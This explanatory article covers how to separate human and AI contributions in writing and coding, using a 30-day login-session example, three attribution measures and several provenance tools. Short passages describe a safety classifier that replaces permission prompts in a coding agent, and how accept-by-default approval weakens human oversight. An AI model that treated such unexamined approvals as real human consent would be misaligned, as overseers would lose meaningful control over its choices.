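# Separating human intent from model suggestion in writing and coding with AI

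## What counts as a person's contribution when a model makes suggestions

In mixed-initiative work, both a person and an AI system can propose the next step. For example, a novelist might ask a chatbot for possible endings and use one of them, or a programmer might let a tool finish a line of code. A suggestion is any text, code, plan or action that the model proposes and the person can accept, change or reject. The finished work contains decisions by both the person and the model, and teachers, employers, courts and model developers may want to know who made which decisions.

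The term "mixed-initiative" is older than today's models. Carbonell (1970) applied it to teaching dialogues between people and computers in *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*, and *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for using the idea in everyday software. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they are best suited to, at the right time. The definition in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) emphasizes control. Either side can start an action, and who leads depends on context and capability rather than being assigned in advance.

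Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook email software. LookOut read the message on the screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. Expected utility determined how high was enough. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user does want an appointment, compared with doing nothing, and let C be the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is then better than waiting whenever the probability exceeds

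p* = C / (B + C).

If acting on a correct guess helps the user four times as much as acting on a wrong one hurts, the program should act whenever the probability that its guess is correct is above one in five. When LookOut was less confident, it asked the user first. This calculation concerns a goal the user already has or lacks, so each guess is either right or wrong. But many suggestions from current models are about things on which the user has no view yet.

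### How the person and the model take turns

Autocomplete has the shortest turns. In the code editor VS Code, the AI assistant GitHub Copilot shows dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor while the programmer types. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or accept only the next word or line. Copilot also suggests edits elsewhere in the file. For example, if the programmer turns a two-dimensional point into a three-dimensional one, Copilot suggests adding the missing coordinate to the distance calculation further down. The programmer sees each suggestion separately, and most are short enough to read in full.

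When a person and a model edit a document together, the model's suggestions extend to whole passages, outlines and plot turns. *Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces* (2017) describes a loop in which human and computer each suggest, produce, evaluate, modify and select in response to the other. In *Incipit* (2026), a current example for literary writing, the model offers candidates and structure in a shared blueprint, and the writer accepts, edits, replaces or rejects them. The blueprint is meant to show the choices made between the prompt and the generated passage, which aren't visible in an ordinary chat.

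A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps to carry out a programming request. Its turns are much longer, so it may settle dozens of questions before the developer looks again. The developer can interrupt it. In VS Code, a new message makes the agent yield after its current step, and a stop command cancels the request. Stopping does not undo edits or commands the agent has already completed.

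Afterwards the developer can read the changes, with removed lines in red and added lines in green, and choose Keep or Undo for each. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* describes an agent that makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct. The developer keeps those nine and undoes the other. GitHub (2025) adopted the labels "Keep" and "Undo" because they better describe what is happening in the editor. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, staging the changes, which means marking them for the next saved version of the project, also keeps any pending edits without the developer pressing Keep.

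Some agents also use permission prompts, which ask the user to allow a specific action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked before every file write and every command. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run without those prompts unless the user or an administrator has set another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated classifier instead checks each action and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

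### A login session that lasts 30 days

Suppose a developer types "add login" to a coding agent. The agent writes a sign-in page, connects it to a database and lets users stay signed in for 30 days. The developer tries the page, finds that it works and keeps the change without commenting on the 30 days.

The number matters because it limits how long a stolen or forgotten login remains usable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades login systems by how much confidence they give that users are who they claim to be. Under NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, users should have to log in again after no more than 30 days at the lowest level and no more than 24 hours at the middle one. At the highest level, a 12-hour limit is mandatory. A US federal agency that makes personal information available online must use at least the middle level. Thirty days is therefore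 the recommended maximum for a low-stakes website, but 30 times the recommended maximum for a government benefits portal.

Even "sessions last 30 days" is ambiguous. Auth.js, a library for adding login to web applications, ends a session by default after 30 days of inactivity, so a user who comes back every week might never have to log in again. NIST's overall limit runs from the last login, regardless of activity. An agent that picks one of these meanings makes a further choice beyond the number of days.

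*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls this kind of choice an implicit assumption. An implicit assumption is a proposition that the prompt does not state, though the code behaves as if it were true. There must also be an alternative that satisfies the prompt equally well but makes the program behave differently on at least one input. The 30-day session meets this definition because the developer specified no duration, and a 24-hour session would also have satisfied the request to add login but would turn away a user who returned after two days. Wu gives a similar example, in which the prompt asks for a login system that returns a session token. A typical model writes code that issues tokens with no expiry logic and stores the passwords with MD5, a weak method of scrambling them.

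The agent was not at fault merely for filling the gap. A login system has to handle old sessions somehow, and a developer who wanted to specify everything would have little use for an agent. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) treats meeting requirements that users expect but never state as an ability worth testing in agents. For example, someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. But with the 30 days, nobody can tell from the finished code whether the agent met the developer's expectation or made a decision where the developer had none.

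### Four questions inside "who contributed this?"

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) begins with two cases. In one, a student types every word of an essay whose central thesis the AI proposed. In the other, a student dictates every goal and constraint for a document, such as a project plan, over a hundred turns and has the model write it. Judging by who typed the words would credit the wrong party in both cases. "Who contributed this?" combines four questions, and the answer to each can be a different party within a single case.

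| Question | 30-day session | Essay the student typed | Plan the person dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the words or code? | The agent | The student | The model |
| Who introduced the idea? | The developer for login, the agent for 30 days | The model, for the thesis | The person |
| What would the person have decided without the suggestion? | Depends on the library and on whether the developer thought about it | Perhaps a different thesis | Much the same plan, in other words |
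| Who examined and endorsed the result? | The developer endorsed it; nothing shows an examination | The student, by handing it in, whether or not they tested the thesis | The person, if they read the draft |

Production is often easy to attribute for typed text, but it can be harder for default settings. If the agent installs Auth.js and leaves its settings alone, sessions last 30 days, although no line of the developer's project contains that number. The people who wrote the library chose it before the developer and the agent began work.

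Who introduced an idea depends on how finely the idea is divided. The developer introduced login, but the agent introduced the requirement that sessions last 30 days. A requirement is one checkable condition that the finished work should meet. Suppose the agent had first asked, "How long should people stay signed in? Thirty days is common," and the developer had typed "30 days". The code would be identical, but the developer would have stated the requirement after the agent raised the question and suggested the answer. This is indirect influence, in which one party's action leads the other to introduce an idea or requirement. Kim and colleagues look for it by tracing goals through recorded conversations.

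An agent's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its input. If the developer would have installed Auth.js by hand and never opened its settings, the agent made no difference to session length, which would have been 30 days either way. With Django, another tool for building websites, the default would have been two weeks, as Fluid Attacks' *Insecure session expiration time* notes. A security specialist might have chosen 24 hours. So an agent can be the sole author of a setting and still make no difference to it, and the size of its counterfactual contribution depends on which developer we imagine working alone.

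Endorsement is the part of a contribution that people most often claim publicly. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT contributed to brainstorming, theoretical refinement and conceptual critique, but assigns sole responsibility for the ideas and conclusions to its author. In *Nobody Did This* (2026), Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues state that they made all planning and thematic decisions without AI, and used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and streamline the structure. Their paper also explains that such editing can be hard to separate from decisions about ideas, because an agent that "cleans up" a team's notes may rearrange the argument and so shift the credit for the main ideas. Both statements may be true, but they cover different things, and each gives only a partial account of who thought of what.

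### Acceptance by default

A person can endorse a suggestion without examining it, and the kept change in the example is evidence only of endorsement. Acceptance by default means accepting a suggestion without an examination that could have led to refusal. Scrolling through the changes does not count as examining the choice of session length if the developer would have kept them whatever the length was.

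*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen without any real carelessness. Nikos, an imagined programmer, is building a website to manage paper submissions for a conference, and he asks an agent to control who can see what. The agent returns a long plan, which says at one point that authors will not see who reviewed their papers. Nikos reads the plan, and the easiest thing is to accept it as it stands. He does not notice that the agent has chosen single-blind review, in which reviewers still see the authors' names, or that double-blind review was an option. He would have wanted double-blind review if asked.

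Silence alone does not prove acceptance by default. The developer who kept the 30-day session without comment may have seen the number and thought it sensible, seen it and had no preference, or never seen it. The acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions or requests that people accept, is ambiguous in the same way. A high rate can come from people who approve without looking or from careful people whose tool makes good suggestions. Telling them apart requires evidence about what people would have done with a bad suggestion.

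Imteyaz and colleagues draw a related distinction in terms of ownership. A worker who prompted, reviewed and accepted a result has procedural ownership of it, but may still lack the kind of authorship that survives scrutiny. In the login case, a simple test would be to ask the developer why sessions last 30 days. A good answer would show that the developer can defend the choice now, but not that they considered it when they kept the change.

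### Why the division matters

Human approval is a safeguard in AI oversight only to the extent that the human could have said no. Kasibatla and colleagues argue that developers hand decisions over to agents, often without realizing it, and the usual checkpoints can miss this. For example, a developer might approve a permission prompt to edit a settings file without considering the session length that the edit sets. An automated classifier that looks for destructive or irreversible actions is unlikely to stop the edit, because the number is easy to change back. Tests may not help either, since Wu points out that code can pass them all and still violate the developer's intent.

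Training on accepted suggestions raises a different problem. LookOut learned when to offer help by watching how the user handled email, and a company that builds coding agents can likewise treat each kept change as a sign of what people want. That inference is sound if the developer examined the 30 days and agreed. But if the developer accepted by default, the company would be recording the model's own choice as a human preference, and training on it could make the next model more likely to choose 30 days for the next person who types "add login".

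Suppose a thief gets into a customer's account through a session that is three weeks old. If the rule relies on sign-off, a named person's formal statement that they answer for a piece of work, it can quickly settle who is responsible for the damage, but not what went wrong. A developer who considered the 30-day session length and approved it made a poor judgment about security, and may need training or a second reviewer. If the developer never saw the number, the tool
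failed to point out an important choice, and a second reviewer reading the same summary could miss it too.

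## Mathematical measures of each party's contribution

A figure such as "25% human" has to be a percentage of some quantity. Researchers have used the information in a text, the variation in a series of decisions, and the value of a finished result. The resulting percentages can differ widely for the same work.

### The information ratio

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how much of a text's information came from the person's prompt. "Information" has a technical meaning here: the less probable a text is, the more information it carries. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these together gives the probability p(y) of the whole text y. The text's information, or surprisal, is

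I(y) = −log p(y).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of one in four carries 2 bits, so a hundred such tokens carry 200 bits.

The model then scores the same text again, this time with the person's prompt x in front of it. A relevant prompt makes the text easier to predict, so the surprisal falls to I(y|x). The size of the fall is the information that the prompt supplied about the text:

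I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x).

The human contribution is the information the prompt x shares with the text y, divided by the total information in the text, I(x;y) / I(y). For example, suppose a text carries 200 bits of information without the prompt and 150 bits once the prompt is known. The prompt accounts for 50 of the 200 bits, so the human contribution is 25%.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts in each of four domains: paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models produce new versions from less and less human input. The models first polished the full text, then worked from a summary, then a title and finally, except for the poems, a subject of a few words. The scores generally fell in that order in all four domains. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 93% and one request for creative writing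 scored 16%.

Xie and colleagues also showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which example in each pair had the higher human contribution. The majority agreed with the score in 95.93% of pairs. However, the two scores in every pair differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the closest calls. The instructions also told the annotators to judge contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output, which is how the score is defined. The result is good evidence that the score matches people's sense of how much information a prompt supplies, but much weaker evidence that people would define contribution this way themselves.

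The percentage also depends on things other than the person's input. The human share fell when Xie and colleagues asked for longer articles from identical titles, and it generally fell when they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Because the measure is a ratio, a low percentage of a long document can represent more human work than a high percentage of a short one.

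Often nobody has the prompt. The same text could then have come from a one-line request or from a person who typed out every word and asked the model to repeat it. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate the minimum human contribution. They assume that if a model plausibly wrote the text, its average surprisal per token, given the unknown prompt, was no higher than some threshold b. The minimum is then

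1 − b / (average surprisal per token without a prompt).

Xie and colleagues had each model answer 2,500 real chat prompts five times, then set b to the average surprisal plus one standard deviation. For Llama-3, b was about 0.55 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The minimum human contribution is therefore 50% for a text averaging 1.1 nats per token and 75% for one averaging 2.2. The estimate is negative for texts averaging below 0.55 nats, which they interpret as needing little or no human input. The estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

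In the login example, the ratio would give the developer credit for the sign-in page to the extent that "add login" makes its code predictable. If the model is equally likely to write "30" for the session length with or without the prompt, the prompt supplies no information about that number, and the developer gets no credit for it. That seems right, since the agent chose the number. But Xie and colleagues tested their measure only on text and leave computer code to future work.

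### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from decisions instead of text. Their model is meant for people who work with automated systems such as alarms, diagnostic aids and weapons. In the simplest version, the system makes a recommendation Y and the person takes an action Z. The person's responsibility is

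Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

H is entropy, the average surprisal of an outcome over many cases. H(Z) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. Responsibility is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

For example, suppose a tool labels half of all code changes "safe" and half "risky". A developer accepts 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the risky ones. Overall the developer accepts half the changes, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the label, the remaining uncertainty is

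−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The developer's responsibility is therefore 47%, even though the developer went against the tool only one time in ten.

The calculation requires the probability of each combination of recommendation and action, and assumes that these probabilities stay constant. To predict responsibility in advance, Douer and Meyer also assume that the person makes the best possible use of the available information, knows how accurate the system is, and cares about the same outcomes as its designers, and that the person and the system have separate sources of information. Under these assumptions, human responsibility falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart. It can be much higher if the person and the designers have different priorities, because the person then has a reason to overrule even an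 accurate system.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator can press a button to flush it with detergent or walk over and look inside first. If the alert is false, flushing ruins the remaining milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Looking inside causes a delay that costs 750 shekels if the container is empty.

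Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day, while only one of the 30 sensors fails in a typical month, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could judge for themselves with 90% accuracy whether a container was empty. Even when an operator thinks a container still holds milk, there is a 99.775% chance that the alert is right. In that case, checking has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and flushing about 11. The best policy is always to flush, so the alert determines the action and the operator's responsibility is zero.

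Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the dairy about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. Only the control-room operator rated the responsibility low. Douer and colleagues describe the five answers as anecdotal. They compare the pattern to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions too much by their character and too little by their situation. They also warn that a person's role responsibility (the duties they answer for) can exceed their causal responsibility (what they actually contributed).

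The supervisor's view has some merit, however. In this scenario, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours. As the supervisor pointed out, the operator could have called to ask. The zero comes from the best general policy for all alerts, and it does not measure what the operator could have found out about this one.

People do not always follow the best policy, either. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, and a red or green light also indicated whether it was. Half the students did an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone worked with both an accurate and a less accurate light.

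| Student's task | Light | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest among students who had the hard task and an accurate light. They trusted their own judgment too much, which raised their measured responsibility and made their decisions worse. A high score on this measure is therefore not always desirable.

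A single decision such as the 30-day session has no entropy to measure, so the model needs many similar decisions. Suppose the agent proposes 30 days to 100 developers, of whom 97 keep it and three change it. Because the suggestion is always the same, knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what a developer will do. H(Z|Y) therefore equals H(Z), and the developers' responsibility is calculated as 100%, although nearly all of them kept the agent's number. If all 100 keep it, both entropies are zero and the ratio is undefined. To measure the suggestion's influence, we would have to compare these developers with others who received a different suggestion or none.

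### Shapley division

The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides a joint result by comparing what different groups could achieve. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which uses it to value the skills of AI agents, gives the standard definition. Let the parties join in every possible order, note how much each one adds on joining, and take the average. For a person and a model, there are only two orders. If v is the value of what each group can achieve, and nobody achieves anything without at least one of them, the person's share is

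½ v(person) + ½ [v(both) − v(model)].

Suppose the person alone would produce a report worth 40 points, the model alone one worth 50, and the two together one worth 100. If the person joins first, the person adds 40 and the model adds 60. If the model joins first, it adds 50 and the person adds the other 50. Averaged over the two orders, the person contributes 45 points and the model 55.

Suppose a better model could produce a report worth 90 on its own, while the joint report is still worth 100. The person adds 40 when joining first but only 10 when joining second, so the person's share falls to 25 and the model's rises to 75. The person did the same work as before but is now easier to replace. An employer deciding whether to pay for the person's help might want a measure that reflects this, but a teacher grading a student's work probably would not.

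The Shapley value is popular because it is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, parties with identical contributions get equal shares, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, and a party's share of two results combined is the sum of its shares of each. But these conditions provide no way to measure the 40 and the 50. Nobody watched this person write the same report alone. The model's figure is also unclear, because somebody has to prompt it, and a detailed prompt already contains human work.

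Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, fill in the missing values for bad outcomes by assuming that the absent parties would have done their best to prevent them. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2. For the second car, the figure is 0.6. The chance of a crash would therefore have been 0.6 if only the second car had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.12 if both had. The responsibilities are:

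- First car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

They add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Both cars did the same thing, but the first bears more responsibility because its braking would have made more difference.

We can apply this method to the login session by treating the 30-day limit as the bad outcome. If the agent could have proposed 24 hours and the developer could have changed 30 days to 24 hours, either could have prevented the outcome, so each gets half the responsibility. But if the developer had no realistic chance of noticing the number, only the agent could have prevented the outcome, so the agent gets all the responsibility. The formula turns an assumption about what the developer could have done into a percentage, but it does not show whether the assumption is true.

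### When surprising input counts as valuable input

The information ratio gives more credit for input that is hard to guess. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) tested it with meaningless input. They asked seven language models to write news articles from titles. In one version, they also told the models to include eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", word for word. The identifiers had nothing to do with the story, but they raised the average measured human contribution by 13 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, a title with random identifiers scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas.

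The score also depended heavily on which prompt the evaluator had. Amin and colleagues rescored the articles that had identifiers, this time using only the request for an article, without the list of identifiers. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average fell from 85% human to 15%, although the articles were the same. A company with the full prompt and a teacher with only part of it could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

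The mathematics explains why. The score for a whole text is an average of the scores for its parts, weighted by how surprising each part is. Suppose the body of an article carries 400 nats and scores 40%, while a list of identifiers carries 100 nats and scores 95% because the prompt contains it. The combined score is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%.

The list raised the score by 11 points, regardless of what the identifiers mean. The estimate for unknown prompts has a similar weakness, since it rises directly with how surprising the text is. Adding eight identifiers to articles by Llama-3.1-8B raised their estimated minimum human contribution from 36% to 68%.

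Xie and colleagues had tried to inflate their score by telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing, but this had little effect because the instructions gave the model nothing specific to copy. Subtler tricks also worked poorly for Amin and colleagues, who raised the score by only about 3 points when they required one or two particular words. Cheating by putting strange codes in a news article would also be easy to spot. The more serious problem is that honest input can be valuable without being surprising. If a developer carefully considers the risks and asks for the common choice of 30 days, the developer gets little credit for that number under the ratio, and less than someone who picks 37 days at random, because the model might well have written 30 anyway.

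Whether a surprising detail matters depends on the task. Amin and colleagues note that an identifier is irrelevant to the substance of a news story but might be the whole point of a laboratory protocol. Removing rare strings from the calculation would therefore remove some real contributions.

### When the person's input came from an earlier suggestion

All three measures require separating the person's input from the model's, but a person's input may be a response to something the model wrote. In the simplest case, a student asks one chatbot for a detailed prompt and pastes it into another, and the information ratio counts that prompt as the student's own work.

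Amin and colleagues show that no method can fix this from the recorded prompt and the final text alone. Suppose the prompt represents a 60% contribution if the student wrote it and 0% if a model did. The record is the same either way, so any method must give the same answer. The safest answer is 30%, which is wrong by 30 points in both cases. A teacher who knows that most students write their own prompts could still make a good estimate for the class. But an accusation against one student requires evidence of how that student worked, such as a revision history or a log of earlier conversations.

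Even a complete log leaves some cases unresolved. In the earlier example, an agent asks how long people should stay signed in and mentions that 30 days is common, and the developer types "30 days". If we count everything the developer typed as human input, the developer gets credit even if they only repeated the agent's idea. If we count only the information that the agent's question had not already made predictable, the developer gets almost no credit, which is unfair if they had settled on 30 days before the agent asked. The log is the same whether or not they had already decided, because it does not record what they were thinking beforehand.

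The Responsibility Quantification model has a related problem because it accounts for the recommendations in Y but not for older ones that the person remembers. If a developer learned to use 30 days from an agent in March and insists on it in June, when the agent proposes seven, the model counts the disagreement as the developer's own contribution. Such learning also breaks the assumption that the probabilities stay the same. Douer and Meyer single out mixed-initiative systems as particularly difficult because the system's proposals may give the person new ideas.

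Shapley division is difficult because it requires estimating what the person would have achieved alone. A writer who has seen the model's outline cannot write the essay without having seen it. An experiment can compare writers who receive suggestions with writers who do not, but that gives an average effect for the group rather than the value for one writer.

### When both would have chosen the same thing

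Suppose the developer wanted sessions to last 30 days from the start, and the agent would have chosen 30 days without being told. If we remove either of them, sessions still last 30 days. The counterfactual contribution of each is therefore zero, although at least one of them must have made the choice.

Shapley division avoids this result. If the outcome is worth 100 and either party could have achieved it alone, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each party 50. *What Is a Skill Worth?* states that "redundant players split the value they duplicate." But the split is the same whether the developer asked for 30 days or kept the agent's setting, because it depends on what each party could have done alone.

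The Responsibility Quantification model assigns a developer zero responsibility if the developer agrees with every AI suggestion. A developer who thinks through a hundred varied suggestions and finds every one right would get the same score as one who accepted all hundred without reading them, because in both cases the suggestions perfectly predict the developer's actions.

There may also be more than one way to achieve a result, such as writing a login system by hand or using an existing library. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether credit should depend on the route that the creator did not choose. They prove that any rule meeting Shapley's four conditions must ignore that route, and that this can reward the worse choice. Suppose a handmade login system is worth 1 point, all due to the developer, and the library provides one worth 100 points with no contribution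 from the developer. Under such a rule, the developer gets 1 point of credit for writing the system by hand and none for using the better one. Dropping the condition that credit for separate results adds up allows other rules, such as dividing credit equally among everyone who could have contributed by any of the routes. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to how scientists cite earlier work without giving each source a numerical weight.

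### Which question each measure answers

These measures cover only two of the four questions about contribution: who introduced an idea, and what would have happened without one of the parties.

| Measure | Question it comes closest to answering | Developer's credit for 30 days if both would have chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Information ratio | Who introduced the idea? It measures how much the recorded prompt helps to predict the text. | Little, if the model was likely to write "30" anyway |
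| Responsibility Quantification model | What would have happened without the person's own judgment? It gives an average over many decisions. | None, if the developer and the agent agree on a long series of varied suggestions |
| Shapley division | What would each party have achieved without the other? It requires a value for each working alone. | Half |

None of the measures shows who typed the words or wrote the code, or whether a person examined the result before endorsing it. For example, someone who ignores every recommendation and decides by tossing a coin has a responsibility of 100% under Douer and Meyer's formula.

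## Records of who typed, pasted or generated each passage

A provenance record logs, during the work, whether a person or a model produced each piece of text or code. Having one reduces the need to estimate who wrote what. Records for code usually use line-level attribution, which labels each line as written by a person or a model. Every record also needs a rule for text whose origin the software did not observe, and the tools below use different rules.

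### Following a change through Git AI

Most programmers keep their projects in Git, which stores successive versions, called commits, and records who made each one. If a developer commits login code, Git lists the developer as its author even if an AI agent wrote it. Git AI, an open-source extension, also records which agent wrote which lines.

Suppose the developer corrects a heading by hand in the file `src/auth.ts` and then asks the agent to "add login".

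1. Just before the agent edits the file, Git AI makes a checkpoint, a snapshot that stays on the developer's computer. It attributes everything that has changed since the last checkpoint to the developer, so the heading counts as human.
2. The agent writes the login code. A command then runs automatically to report the edit and make a second checkpoint. Git AI compares the two snapshots and labels the difference as AI-written. It also records the agent, model and prompt.
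3. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one list and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which leaves the commit itself unchanged. The note might attribute lines 10 to 21 of `src/auth.ts` to one agent session. It also names the model and the human author, and links to the conversation.

Developers often tidy up their commits afterwards. A rebase recreates a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and a squash combines several commits into one. Both produce new commits, and notes attached to the old ones would normally be left behind, so Git AI copies or merges the notes onto the new commits, typically within a tenth of a second. To identify who wrote a particular line, even months later, the software finds the commit that last changed it and looks up the line in that commit's note.

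Attribution has known gaps, including `git mv`, which moves or renames files, and two less common commands that alter a project's history. But line-level attribution does cover code that an agent writes by running a command instead of using its editing tool, according to Git AI.

The AI label is good evidence because it comes from the agent's own report. Git AI does not guess from the style of the code, and its documentation calls "detecting" AI code an anti-pattern. The human label is weaker, since it only means that no supported agent reported the change. If the developer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser, no agent reports it, and Git AI counts it as the developer's work.

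Git AI has since become part of OpenAI, according to its website. OpenAI makes Codex, one of the coding agents that Git AI tracks, and therefore has a commercial interest in the comparisons customers make with the tool. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a news listing of 13 September, says that OpenAI hired the founders to help show what Codex is worth to customers. The basic tool is still free and open source, according to Git AI, and also tracks other companies' agents. By default, it keeps its notes in the customer's own project, where the customer can inspect them.

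### The Agent Trace format

A company that uses several coding tools might want all of them to keep records in the same form. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January by the company that makes the Cursor code editor, proposes a common format. Each record must have a version number, a unique identifier, a time and a list of files. The main remaining fields would look like this for the login code:

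| Field | What it contains | Login example |
|---|---|---|
| `vcs` | The version control system and the version of the project | Git and the commit's identifier |
| `tool` | The software that produced the code | Cursor, with its version number |
| `path` | The file | `src/auth.ts` |
| `url` | A link to the conversation | The conversation that began with "add login" |
| `contributor` | The type of contributor and, for AI, the model | `ai` and the model's name |
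| `ranges` | The first and last line of each passage, with an optional fingerprint of its content | Lines 10 to 21 |
| `metadata` | Anything else a company wants to add | A confidence of 0.95 |

The four contributor types are human, AI, mixed and unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. A record can describe a whole file or a range of lines, but nothing smaller than a line. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, helps tools recognize a passage that has moved.

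Cursor says the format is not meant to track legal ownership or copyright, identify the training data behind a model's output, judge whether the code is good, or require any particular interface. The format has no standard field for recording whether anyone read or approved the lines, although a company could add one under `metadata`.

At the end of November 2026, Agent Trace was still at version 0.1.0 and a "request for comments", a draft open to suggestions. Its formal rules require a two-part version number such as 1.0, so its own example of a minimal valid record, numbered 0.1.0, would fail them. More importantly, the draft leaves each tool to decide how to store records and what to do with them after a rebase or merge. Two tools could therefore follow the format and still disagree about who wrote a line once the project's history has changed.

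### Records for prose

Writers rarely use Git, so researchers have built similar records into text editors. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues, 2024) describes HaLLMark, an editor that has GPT-4 in a side panel and stores every prompt and response. When the writer pastes words from a response into the document, HaLLMark colors them orange and links them to the prompt. A pie chart shows the percentage of text written by the writer and by GPT-4, and a timeline shows when the writer typed and when they asked for help.

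If the writer rewrites part of an orange passage, that part loses its color and counts as the writer's own. A writer who feels the AI still influenced it can mark it green by hand. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect such influence automatically, by measuring how closely the rewritten text matched the AI's response and by using a classifier for AI-written text. They dropped both methods as too unreliable.

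Thirteen published creative writers tested HaLLMark by each writing two short stories, with 20 minutes per story. They used HaLLMark for one story and an ordinary editor with a GPT-4 chat panel for the other. On average, AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others. The writers were also more comfortable with the idea of publishing the HaLLMark story under their own name, rating their comfort at 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39 for the other story.

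But the writers asked for new text about equally often, averaging 5.66 requests in the ordinary editor and 6.29 in HaLLMark. One said the colored text and the pie chart had encouraged them to modify what the machine generated. Changing the words lowers the AI's percentage even if the plot idea stays. The study is therefore reasonable evidence, from a small group, that writers who can see the record keep fewer of the AI's exact words, but much weaker evidence that they use fewer of its ideas.

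Whether a story complies with a rule can also depend on how AI-generated text is defined. Hoque and colleagues cite a 5% limit on such text from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, which did not explain how to measure it. The average HaLLMark story is below the limit, with 3.48% AI-generated text. But the writers marked a further 2.99% as AI-influenced, and counting that would bring the total to 6.47%.

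HaLLMark is mainly for writers. Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2025), in *DraftMarks*, designed a display for teachers and other readers. For each AI-generated passage, the software keeps the prompt and the complete original response. It saves a new version of the document whenever the writer inserts an AI passage, removes one entirely or deletes at least ten characters from one. The reader sees the finished essay with marks that look like traces on paper:

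- Masking tape covers text that the AI generated. Crumpled tape means that the writer deleted some of the words.
- Smudges mark text whose tone the AI changed.
- Eraser crumbs lead to the writer's prompts.
- Glue residue marks a place where the writer removed an AI passage, and clicking on it brings the passage back into view.

Removed passages can be important. In a hypothetical example from Siddiqui and colleagues, a student, Lavender, has the AI write an outline, deletes it and then writes an essay with much the same structure. Few of the AI's sentences remain, so the percentage of AI-written words would be low. The teacher finds the outline through the glue residue that marks the deleted text.

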